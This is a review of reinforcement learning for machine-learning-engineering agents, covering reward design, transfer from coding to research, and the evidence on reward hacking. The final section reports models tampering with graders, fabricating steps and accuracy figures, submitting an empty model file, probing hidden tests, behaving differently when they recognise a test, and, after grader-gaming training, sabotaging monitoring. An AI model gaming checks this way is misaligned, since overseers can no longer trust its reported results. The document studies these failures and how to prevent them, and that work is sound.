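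The copy of the model that inserts the print statements stays fixed during training. If the model in training inserted its own, it could learn to print "trained model" without training anything. Once it can produce valid submissions, it also gains little from printing phrases for partial credit, because a real score earns much more. However, a valid submission can earn less than a program that never works, which gets −10. This can happen in competitions where a lower score is better, because the reward is the score with its sign reversed. In one of these, the untrained model scored 11.48, so its reward was −11.48.

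Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22.06% on average over ordinary training, far more than the duration correction did. Without partial credit, some training runs never began to improve. In one, on a competition to diagnose plant diseases from photographs, the model never produced a valid submission.

In another failure, the program worked but didn't train anything. The competition was to pick out the words that carry a tweet's sentiment, and the score measures word overlap with the right answer. The model copied the overlap formula into its program and used it to pick a word from each test tweet. Partial credit does not directly discourage this shortcut, because it stops counting once a submission is valid. It can only help more real training scripts get far enough to outscore the shortcut.

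### A small trained model against larger prompted ones

Yang and colleagues compared the trained model with larger models that ran in the AIDE scaffold for 24 hours, or for 100 hours in one set of GPT-4o runs. The trained model scored 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average across 12 competitions. The table shows seven of the competitions, with each score averaged over three runs.

| Competition | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, 100 hours | Qwen2.5-3B, trained |
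|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Sentiment phrases in tweets | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | Lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.451 | 1.081 |
| Essay grading | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Patent phrase matching | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |
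| Plant diseases | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Yang and colleagues count eight competitions on which the trained model had the best score. Their published scores show only seven, because the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.939 on one table-based competition, while the trained model scored 0.913. Part of the 22% also comes from unreliable runs by Claude. On another table-based competition, Claude's three runs averaged 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315, while GPT-4o scored 0.957 and the trained model 0.951.

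The main limitation is that Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each competition and then scored it on that same competition. The same grader produced the reward and the final score, so the model got feedback from the test answers throughout training. MLE-bench does not normally give prompted agents that feedback. The reported result is also the best of 128 final attempts, chosen by test score. On the pizza competition, the best of only eight attempts scored 0.621, slightly below Claude's score.

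The choice of competitions also helped. In their 2025 preprint, Yang and colleagues kept only those where the untrained model produced at least one valid submission in 128 tries. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can be an effective way to search for a solution to one known problem. It did not test whether a single agent could learn many tasks and do well on new ones, which Yang and colleagues left as an open question.

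The baselines, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also date from 2024, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a small trained model to beat a current frontier model. Each competition took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computing for one good submission, and it would be easier to justify if the skill carried over to other work.

### Charging for time

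Yang later took nearly the opposite approach with another colleague. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat running time as a cost and train for reward per unit of time. They estimate from past attempts how much reward a second of computing can earn, and subtract that amount for every second a program runs:

$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\Delta t$$

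With an illustrative penalty of 0.001 per second, a one-second program that scores 0.64 gets 0.639, while a 100-second program that scores 0.65 gets 0.55. This reward would favour the fast pizza program that the duration-aware gradient was meant to avoid. Whether to penalise time depends on the purpose. A team that will use a model for years should accept a slow training run for a small gain, but a team screening hundreds of ideas may prefer quick results.

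Penalizing running time creates a new way to game the reward. If failed programs scored zero and were penalized only for the time they used, a program that crashed immediately would get a higher reward than an honest attempt whose time penalty exceeded its score. Tian and Yang therefore give every failure a penalty of −10 and the time penalty for the full time limit, which was 600 seconds on most competitions and 1,200 on four.

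They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's easier subset. Within a fixed running-time budget, its scores averaged 19.2% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, excluding the largest and smallest differences. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the margin below the target loss of 3.28 was 85.7% larger. In that test, the small model only proposed changes, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the code. They compared their method with ordinary training, so the results do not show which way of handling time works better.

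### Shrinking the experiments

Zhou and colleagues at Meta shortened the experiments themselves. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. The competitions they started from have about four million examples each on average, and processing the data takes most of the running time. Deleting most of those examples would change the test sets and make the human leaderboards useless as a standard.

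One model extracts the structure of a real competition and applies it to a new subject. Another writes a program that generates the data according to a hidden rule, and trains simple baselines to set the score thresholds. A third writes the grader, and a fourth writes the task description. In one case, a competition to identify animals in 196,157 photographs became a task to classify road damage in 147 artificial, motion-blurred images. Of 1,200 initial designs based on 60 competitions, 912 passed the checks, and the team used 848 for training. The average script ran in 14 seconds instead of 196.

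The reward rises in stages. An attempt earns 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission, and up to 0.6 for passing thresholds that represent the median competitor and the three medals. The 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 27.3% of the test competitions with the staged reward, and in 13.6% when the team rewarded only formatting and the gold threshold.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested their models on real competitions that they had not used to build the training tasks. On the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, a model with eight billion weights won five medals after training, up from three. A model with 14 billion went from four to five, and one with 30 billion from three to six. The 66.9% gain they report for the smallest model thus amounts to two more medals. On the 62 test competitions of MLE-Dojo, the largest model's average position against human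 competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 on a scale of 100. But in the AIDE scaffold on MLE-bench Lite, that model won no more medals than before training.

These results are modest evidence that practice on tiny experiments carries over to larger ones, since scripts could run for only 90 seconds in training but up to four hours in the final test. However, small datasets make scores noisy. If 50 examples are set aside for testing, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of almost six percentage points, enough to move it across a medal threshold by luck. The benefits of methods that need a lot of data are also unlikely to appear with only 150 examples. The team excluded every attempt that exceeded the time limit from the training updates, so training could never reinforce a solution that needed more than 90 seconds per run.

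### Learning from single steps

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps real competitions but shortens the rollouts. The agent makes one change to a program, runs it once and receives a reward. An earlier system, ML-Agent, also learned from single steps. AceGRPO saves the new program and its output as a starting point for later practice, in which the agent tries to debug the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked.

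Most of the saved exercises would soon be too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. To choose among them, Cai and colleagues score each one by the rewards from its latest group of eight attempts:

$$P = \text{std}(r) \times (1 - \text{mean}(r))$$

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation and the score are zero. If four earn 0 and four earn 0.8, the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Once the collection of exercises is full, the system is about 11 times as likely to choose this exercise as one with a score of zero. Another rule makes the system less likely to choose recently used exercises, so that a few exercises do not take up all the practice.

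The reward gives 70% weight to the quality of the solution and 30% to its improvement over the previous version. In a shorter test without the improvement term, the trained model won fewer medals than the untrained one.

The team trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 134 competitions that do not overlap with MLE-bench. Its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, compared with 56.1% for GPT-5.2 in the same setup. Ordinary group-relative training with the same number of updates reached 34.9%. The trained model needed an average of 3.7 steps to produce its first valid submission, down from 18.5. Without the reuse of past executions, the medal rate was 45.5%, and without the selection rule it was 42.7%. The main result varied by 8.6 points between repeats, so these two differences are weak evidence about how much each part contributes.

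The higher medal rate does not show that this method is better than SandMLE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals in 31.8% of competitions in Zhou and colleagues' setup and in 60.6% of the same competitions in Cai and colleagues' setup, so the scaffold and time limits account for much of the difference.

Training took two days, with 16 H200 GPUs for the language model and 80 RTX 4090s, which are less powerful consumer GPUs, for the experiments. The run included at least 25,600 attempts, so each attempt had at most nine minutes of RTX 4090 time on average.

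### Experiments that last for days

None of these methods trained an agent on experiments that last for days, and neither did research on language-model training itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposes ideas in words, and an automated system turns them into code and runs the experiments. For pre-training, the reward is one divided by the validation loss. The best pre-training recipe its search found took 19.7 minutes. *AgentJet* (2026) describes managing experiments that last hours to days as a less explored problem. Its software lets agents schedule and run such experiments, but it keeps those agents separate from the training process, so they do not learn from the results.

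Even evaluation takes a lot of compute when tasks last hours. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours, which required 756 rollouts. A training run as large as Zhou and colleagues' would need more than eight times as many rollouts.

Updating the model while long experiments are still running would reduce the waiting, and Cai and colleagues already do this. But with day-long experiments, many attempts would come from a version of the model that is dozens of updates old. The clipping in standard methods limits how much the model can learn from these attempts, because the probabilities of their tokens may have changed too much.

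Short practice experiments avoid the delay but leave out some of the problems that arise in long runs. For example, a 90-second run would not have revealed the parser fault that made training collapse in *Arctic-SWE*. An agent that supervises a long run also has to decide whether a rise in the loss on the second day is harmless or a reason to stop, and it gets little practice at this if every run ends within minutes.

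Rewarding single steps also undervalues experiments whose benefits are delayed. A researcher may spend a day on an experiment that improves nothing but rules out one explanation for a failure. Cai and colleagues' reward gives no credit for that knowledge, even if it leads to a large improvement later. A reward at the end of the project could include that benefit, but it would come after weeks of work and would not show which decisions had helped.

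## Whether coding training carries over to research engineering

Software tasks take much less time than long machine learning experiments. If training on software also made models better at these experiments, an AI laboratory could train mainly on software and keep the experiments for evaluation. This depends on transfer, which is improvement on kinds of tasks that the model did not train on.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

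The cleanest test compares two copies of one model, one trained further by reinforcement learning on software tasks only and the other left unchanged. Both attempt machine learning research tasks that neither has seen, with the same scaffold, time limit and hardware. Since the copies differ only in the software training, a reliable difference between their scores must come from that training.

Training two more copies would make the result easier to interpret. One would train directly on machine learning tasks, with the same amount of compute as the software-trained copy. The other would train on agent tasks that involve no programming, such as office work. If the office-trained copy improved as much as the software-trained one, the benefit would come from general habits, such as checking one's work, rather than from programming skill.

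The first three copies give a simple measure of transfer:

$$T = \frac{R_{\text{software}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where *R* is each copy's score on the research tasks. If the untrained copy scores 40%, the software-trained copy 50% and the directly trained copy 70%, *T* is 10/30, so software practice achieves a third of what direct practice does. Software training could still be worthwhile at that ratio, because good machine learning environments are harder to build and run.

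There is reason to expect partial transfer, since the two kinds of work share some skills but not others.

| Skill | Repairing software | Running a machine learning experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading repositories | Find the function behind a reported bug | Find where the code sets the learning rate |
| Debugging | Trace a failing test to its cause | Trace an abnormal loss to its cause |
| Using tools | Edit files and run tests | Edit files, then launch and monitor jobs |
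| Persisting over long tasks | Keep track of 20 requirements | Keep track of 20 runs |
| Designing controls | Rarely needed, because the old code provides the comparison | Choose a baseline with the same data, tuning and computing |
| Reading noisy curves | Rarely needed, because a test passes or fails | Judge whether a gap between two losses exceeds the seed noise |
| Dividing a compute budget | Rarely needed, because another test run costs almost nothing | Choose between one long run and ten short ones |

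Coding training should help an agent get an experiment working, but it gives much less practice in making the experiment informative. For example, an agent might carefully tune the learning rate for a new training method while leaving an old method at its default. Even if the code passes every test, comparing the results would give only weak evidence about which method is better.

### Models trained on software

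No published study appears to have run the full experiment, but the training in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) came close to what it would require. The three researchers, who work at the data company Surge AI, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written for the company. In 1,000 of these tasks, the model had to change a real repository. In the other 700, it had to produce a finished result in a command-line environment.

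The reward was the fraction of the requested checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but failed a single old test earned 0. After about one pass through the tasks, the team compared the trained model with the original on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After |
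|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, different scaffold | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, different scaffold | 5.0% | 25.0% |

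The pooled improvement has a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. The individual results are less certain. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from solving one of only 20 tasks to solving five.

Machine learning is one of seven domains in Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon also includes some machine learning engineering, but Mehta and colleagues published only total scores. The trained model solved five more tasks than the original model on Terminal-Bench 4, and all, some or none of those could be machine learning tasks. The study shows that software training can carry over to longer and less familiar technical work, but not whether it carries over to research engineering.

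The attempts give some idea of what carried over. Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all of them. It also took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE, down from 150 before training.

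Another case is closer to research. The task was to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem, with no reference solution available. The original model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and checked its solver against data based on the same assumption. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, then calculated the input that would produce it. Using this pair as an independent check exposed an instability before submission. Checking a result against independent evidence is also part of designing a good experiment, so software training may develop some of the skills that the table marks as rarely needed.

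These examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they do not show how often its habits changed. Not every software training run has such benefits. In the *SPROUT* experiments, ordinary group-relative training on repository tasks lowered scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. Mehta and colleagues included command-line tasks in their training and gave partial credit, and either choice might explain the difference.

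*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested its model on machine learning tasks, but its software stage used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three stages and measured how often the model won medals on MLE-bench Lite after each stage.

| Training so far | Medal rate | Added by this stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| Imitation of coding and general tool use | 47.0% | 9.1 points |
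| Imitation of machine learning and scientific experiments | 62.1% | 15.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning on machine learning tasks | 72.7% | 10.6 points |

The coding stage supplied about a quarter of the total gain. This is not an estimate of *T*, because the stages used different amounts of data and built on each other. The coding stage came first, so it may have produced the easiest gains, and it may also have made the later stages more effective. The percentages are consistent with 25 medals in 66 attempts before training and 31 after the coding stage, a difference of six. The same stage also included general tool use, which may account for some of the six.

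Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose by 5.8 points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The team hypothesizes that these gains came from better habits in long tasks, such as keeping track of the main goal and verifying results.

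This result supports broad transfer but weakens the case that programming practice itself causes it. If training on office work improves performance on software repair, then training on software repair may improve research engineering for reasons that have little to do with code. Both studies come from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks have wide benefits.

### From a few machine learning tasks to new ones

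Transfer within machine learning is easier to study, because the same graders can score both the practice tasks and the new ones. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on nine tasks and tested it on ten others from MLE-bench. The model first learned to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. It then trained on single decisions with reinforcement learning, starting from 10,000 situations in those recordings.

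A crash or an invalid action earned −1, and a valid action that did not edit the code earned 0. A successful edit earned

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{start}}}$$

where *m* is the task's score, *start* refers to the script that the agent received and *best* to the best score that people had achieved. If the original script was 60% accurate and the best human solution 90%, an edit that raised accuracy from 70% to 76% earned 6/30, or 0.2. Dividing by the distance to the best human score puts tasks with different measures on a roughly common scale.

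On the ten unseen tasks, the trained model improved on the starting script's score by 15.9% on average. An untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B in the same kind of scaffold managed 1.6%. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, reached at most 6.7% across three scaffolds, and GPT-5 reached between 14.4% and 16.5%. (These averages leave out three practice tasks that the paper's overall averages include.)

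Two of the ten tasks, one on removing noise from images and one on whales, account for 79% of the total improvement behind that average. The median improvement was only 1.8%. Relative improvement also depends on the measure, because an error can easily fall by half, whereas an accuracy of 95% cannot rise by more than about 5%.

The average gain on unseen tasks grew with the number of practice tasks. It was close to zero after imitation alone, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 3% with three tasks, about 6% with six, and about 16% with all nine. Variety therefore seems to matter, although the last three tasks may have been unusually useful.

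Practice can also fail to generalise. When Liu and colleagues skipped their imitation stage and started reinforcement learning from the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained agent gained about 13% on the practice tasks but lost about 12% on the new ones. They attribute this to the absence of the imitation data, which deliberately covered a wide range of ideas to give reinforcement learning more varied actions to choose from.

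All ten test tasks had the same form as the practice tasks, with a dataset, a starting script and a score to improve. The experiment therefore shows transfer across subjects and data types but not to a different kind of research. The same limit applies to SandMLE, where Zhou and colleagues trained on miniature tasks and obtained gains on real competitions.

Du and colleagues also tested their model on work less like competitions. In MLS-Bench-Lite, an agent improves one algorithm inside a fixed research program, for example a method for discovering causes in data. Training raised the mean reward on 12 such tasks from 0.322 to 0.425. The reward rose on ten tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on one. In another test, the agent wrote a scaffold to help a small fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve competition mathematics. On problems from years that the agent had not used, the small model scored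 20.0% with the initial scaffold, 23.3% with the untrained agent's scaffold and 43.7% with the trained agent's. Most of this gain came from imitation, since the small model already scored 38.1% with the scaffold the agent wrote before reinforcement learning.

### Reproducing published results

A research paper usually requires more than one algorithm or one score. PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch. A language model grades their work against a detailed rubric. The benchmark covers more of a research project than a competition does, but the model has to grade much of the work by reading it.

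NatureBench, from 2026, uses an executable grader. It has 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals, and it hides both the test answers and the paper's method from the agent. The grader compares the agent's result *m* with the published one:

$$g = \pm\,\frac{m - m_{\text{paper}}}{|m_{\text{paper}}|}$$

where the sign makes higher values better. An agent matches the paper if *g* is at least 0, and surpasses it if *g* is above 0.1. If a paper reported an accuracy of 80%, the agent would need 80% to match it and more than 88% to surpass it. The agent can use any method, so the benchmark measures whether it achieves the result, not whether it can carry out the experiments that the paper describes.

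In *Frontis-MA1*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model that Du and colleagues used on machine learning tasks, then tested it on ten NatureBench tasks. With the search software held fixed, training raised the number of papers the model matched from five to seven and the number it surpassed from two to three. Better search software had at least as large an effect, raising the number of papers the untrained model matched from two with an older program to five with the team's own.

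After training, Du and colleagues' model matched seven of these papers, up from four, and surpassed five, up from none. But the training included scientific tasks that they had built from other papers in the same family of journals, following NatureBench's approach, so the model was tested on a kind of task it had already trained on.

### When coding and research scores rise together

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was the first to directly compare AI agents with human experts on realistic research engineering. The benchmark has seven open-ended environments, with tasks such as writing a fast kernel and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting point in 82% of attempts and matched or exceeded a strong reference solution in 24%.

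Agents worked quickly at first but gained less than the experts from additional time. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per environment, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours. The experts scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the comparison is out of date. *OWE-Bench* (2026) is more recent and has 26 long engineering tasks in several domains. Its scores measure progress from a baseline towards a ceiling. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an average of 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. Current agents can use long time limits, but they differ greatly in how much of the time they use. Astra used 95% of it on average, while a model called Inkling used 8%. Laboratories also test agents on tasks from their own research, which are closer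 to research engineering.

Research scores have risen from one model to the next. The table shows how many of the ten NatureBench papers each model matched and surpassed. The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and the others in Claude Code.

| Developer | Earlier model | Matched | Surpassed | Next model | Matched | Surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 7 |
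| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 7 | 3 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 | 3 | GLM-5.2 | 10 | 7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 0 | MiniMax-M3 | 7 | 3 |

Both measures rose for all four developers, in a year when the best models also came close to solving every task on the SWE-bench benchmarks. But ten tasks give a rough measure. In Du and colleagues' results, GLM-5.3 matched nine papers and surpassed five, slightly fewer than its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

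A rise in both kinds of score does not show that one caused the other. The gain in a model's research score between two releases is roughly

$$\Delta R = G + \tau C + D$$

where *G* is the contribution of better pretraining and larger scale, *C* the improvement in coding from reinforcement learning on code, τ the share of that improvement that carries over, and *D* the contribution of direct training on research tasks. Suppose the research score rises by 20 points and pretraining accounts for five. Coding practice could have supplied the other 15, or direct training could have supplied all 15 with no transfer at all. Outsiders see only the total. In the controlled experiment, both copies have the same pretraining and neither trains on research tasks, so *G* and *D* are zero and the difference is due to transfer.

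AI companies may be training models directly on machine learning engineering tasks without disclosing it. This is a serious possibility because the tasks are not hard to produce. *Frontis-MA1* built 5,758 executable machine learning tasks, largely from public Kaggle data. A large AI company could do the same, and it seldom has a reason to publish the list of tasks.

Coding and machine learning are probably separable skills to some degree. If one general ability determined both, the same models should lead in each. On *OWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 came second in software engineering with 49.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second in machine learning with 53.2%. GPT-6 Astra came second overall but in neither of these domains. This evidence is weak, because each domain has only a handful of tasks and luck could explain the different rankings.

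### Broad transfer or direct training

The case for broad transfer rests on training runs that improved models on tasks well beyond those they were trained on. The Surge AI results are one example. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes another, in which the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a model with reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments. The model improved on code, other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, but the evaluations did not include machine learning research.

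In *daVinci-Env* (2026), training on software tasks raised two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 5.8 and 8.9 points, but raised their scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by only 1.4 and 2.9 points. This training seems to improve how models work through problems more than it adds knowledge. Better problem-solving would be enough for much of research engineering, since large models already contain a lot of knowledge about machine learning.

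*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents generalise better after training in environments that show them a lot of information and require complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent sees also made it more robust in new domains. Large repositories already contain plenty of irrelevant detail, and working in them often requires long plans, so realistic software tasks should transfer better than short programming puzzles.

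One reason to train agents directly on research engineering is that software tasks rarely exercise some of the skills it requires. For example, an agent learns little about dividing a compute budget if every check uses little compute. Xiaomi's practice also suggests that developers do not rely on coding skills transferring to other areas. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as coding, search, tool use and mathematics, then taught one model to combine their skills. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if coding practice could fully replace training in the other areas.

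The evidence favours adding direct training to coding practice. In Du and colleagues' staged comparison, the only result here that measures both on machine learning tasks, direct training added 25.7 points after coding and tool use had added 9.1. The second imitation stage used 636 recorded attempts, so direct training need not require much data. The method matters, though, since standard group-relative training on the same tasks lowered the medal rate from 62.1% to 56.1%. Du and colleagues got their improvement by rewarding each group of decisions according to the experiment that followed, instead of waiting for the end of the attempt.

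A laboratory may not need to train on research tasks to get a useful research engineer. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both much larger general models, reached the same 72.7% as Du and colleagues' specialist, which had learned much of its skill by imitating GLM-5.2. Nobody outside the companies that built the larger models knows how much they were trained directly on research tasks. Coding ability and scale may be enough for the common parts of the work, and direct training may improve the rest.

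Even direct training has so far helped systems find better solutions more than it has helped them choose research directions. *Frontis-MA1* describes its system as better equipped to optimise solutions than to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, because the reward measures how well a program scores, not whether the research direction was promising.

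## When the score rises and the research does not improve

An agent can report a training recipe that beats the old one by two points on a benchmark and still give the laboratory nothing useful. The agent may have tampered with the evaluation, which is grader gaming. It may have tried 100 useless recipes and reported the one that scored highest by chance, which is selection error. Or the recipe may help the small model in the experiment but not the large one the laboratory wants to train, which is failed scaling. A more secure grader could prevent tampering, and a second run would reveal a lucky result, but only larger experiments can show whether a recipe scales.

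### How often agents game their graders

In 2025, METR found that several models, especially OpenAI's o3, often raised their RE-Bench scores by exploiting the test environment instead of doing the research engineering. This gaming was most common in a task that asked the agent to speed up a fine-tuning script while leaving the resulting model weights almost unchanged. METR reported it in almost every attempt at that task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

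METR also tested whether different instructions would help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the script | 70% |

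No prompt wording came close to stopping the behaviour. The differences between prompts may be chance, since all five rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per prompt.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that all had honest solutions. The most common exploits were skipping or fabricating earlier steps (31%) and copying answers from files that the task did not mention (24%). Other agents edited the code that measured their work, or wrote programs that handled only the visible test cases. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. The agent read the submission checker, saw that it never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

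Gaming rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Every model gamed more on harder versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate rose to 19.6% for o3 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5.

More recent rates appear in Rogero's review, *Reward Hacking* (which summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview), and peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

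| 2026 | Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to game early tasks from MirrorCode, a software benchmark | About 80% | Rogero |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Gaming on coding problems with no honest solution | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Solved SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the agent had retrieved a known fix | 63% | Rogero |
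| November | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gaming in environments with deliberate temptations | About 30% | peralice |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gaming in the same environments | About 10% | peralice |

Only the last two rates are comparable with each other. The highest rates come from tasks that make gaming unusually attractive, so they do not show how often models game ordinary work. But the problem is widespread. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some outside coding, and found that all of them exploited flaws in their instructions, Grok 4 the most.

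Gaming also distorts measurements of AI progress. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4's time horizon would have risen to about 13 hours, above that of Claude Opus 4.6, if METR had counted the gamed runs as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

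The newest models appear to cheat less, but part of the improvement may exist only under test conditions. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

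In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that these figures do not show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Some apparent gaming comes from ambiguous instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would evaluate its ability. The model used an outside chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts and lost every game. The clearer wording worked here, but instructions for a research task can rarely list every method that would defeat its purpose.

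### What gamed rewards do in training

In training, gaming does the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose a model games the grader in 5% of attempts. On an easy task where it succeeds honestly in another 80%, about 6% of the rewarded attempts are gamed. On a hard task where it succeeds honestly in only 2%, about 71% are gamed, so the updates mostly reinforce the exploit. The group-relative formula makes this worse because it gives larger advantages to rare successes.

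Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training was mainly imitation, gamed 0.6% of tasks, while R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, gamed 13.9%. The models differ in their entire post-training, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tested what o3 does when a person's wishes conflict with what the grader rewards. o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. The zero rates for the Claude 4.5 models, whose training also included reinforcement learning, suggest that developers can limit the effect, at least on standard tasks.

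Anthropic studied the wider effects in 2025 by training models in coding environments with exploitable graders. Once the models had learned to exploit the graders, they also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding tests. They deceived people, cooperated with malicious actors and disrupted monitoring systems. They also sabotaged safety research, which makes a model a poor research assistant even if it writes excellent code. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

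Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and described the available exploits in the prompt. After 24 updates, the models that had learned to game the tests did so in nearly every attempt. They also scored higher on measures of misaligned behaviour, such as framing a colleague for a legal violation so that the firm would expand the AI's role. Models trained on a repaired version of the environment showed no such change.

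Both experiments made gaming far easier than a careful developer would. They show what can happen when a model learns to game nearly everything, but not how much harm a gaming rate of one or two percent does.

### How well the remedies for gaming work

Securing the environment has the best measured results against gaming. Thaman randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step, protected the evaluation files and restricted what the agent could read. The gaming rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the evaluation alone cut gaming by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone cut it by 36.9%, so the measures work best together.

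Hidden tests catch programs that handle only the visible cases, provided the tests stay hidden. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Hidden checks can also encourage gaming. Thaman found that gaming rose sharply when chains of tasks reached the first step that agents could not check for themselves.
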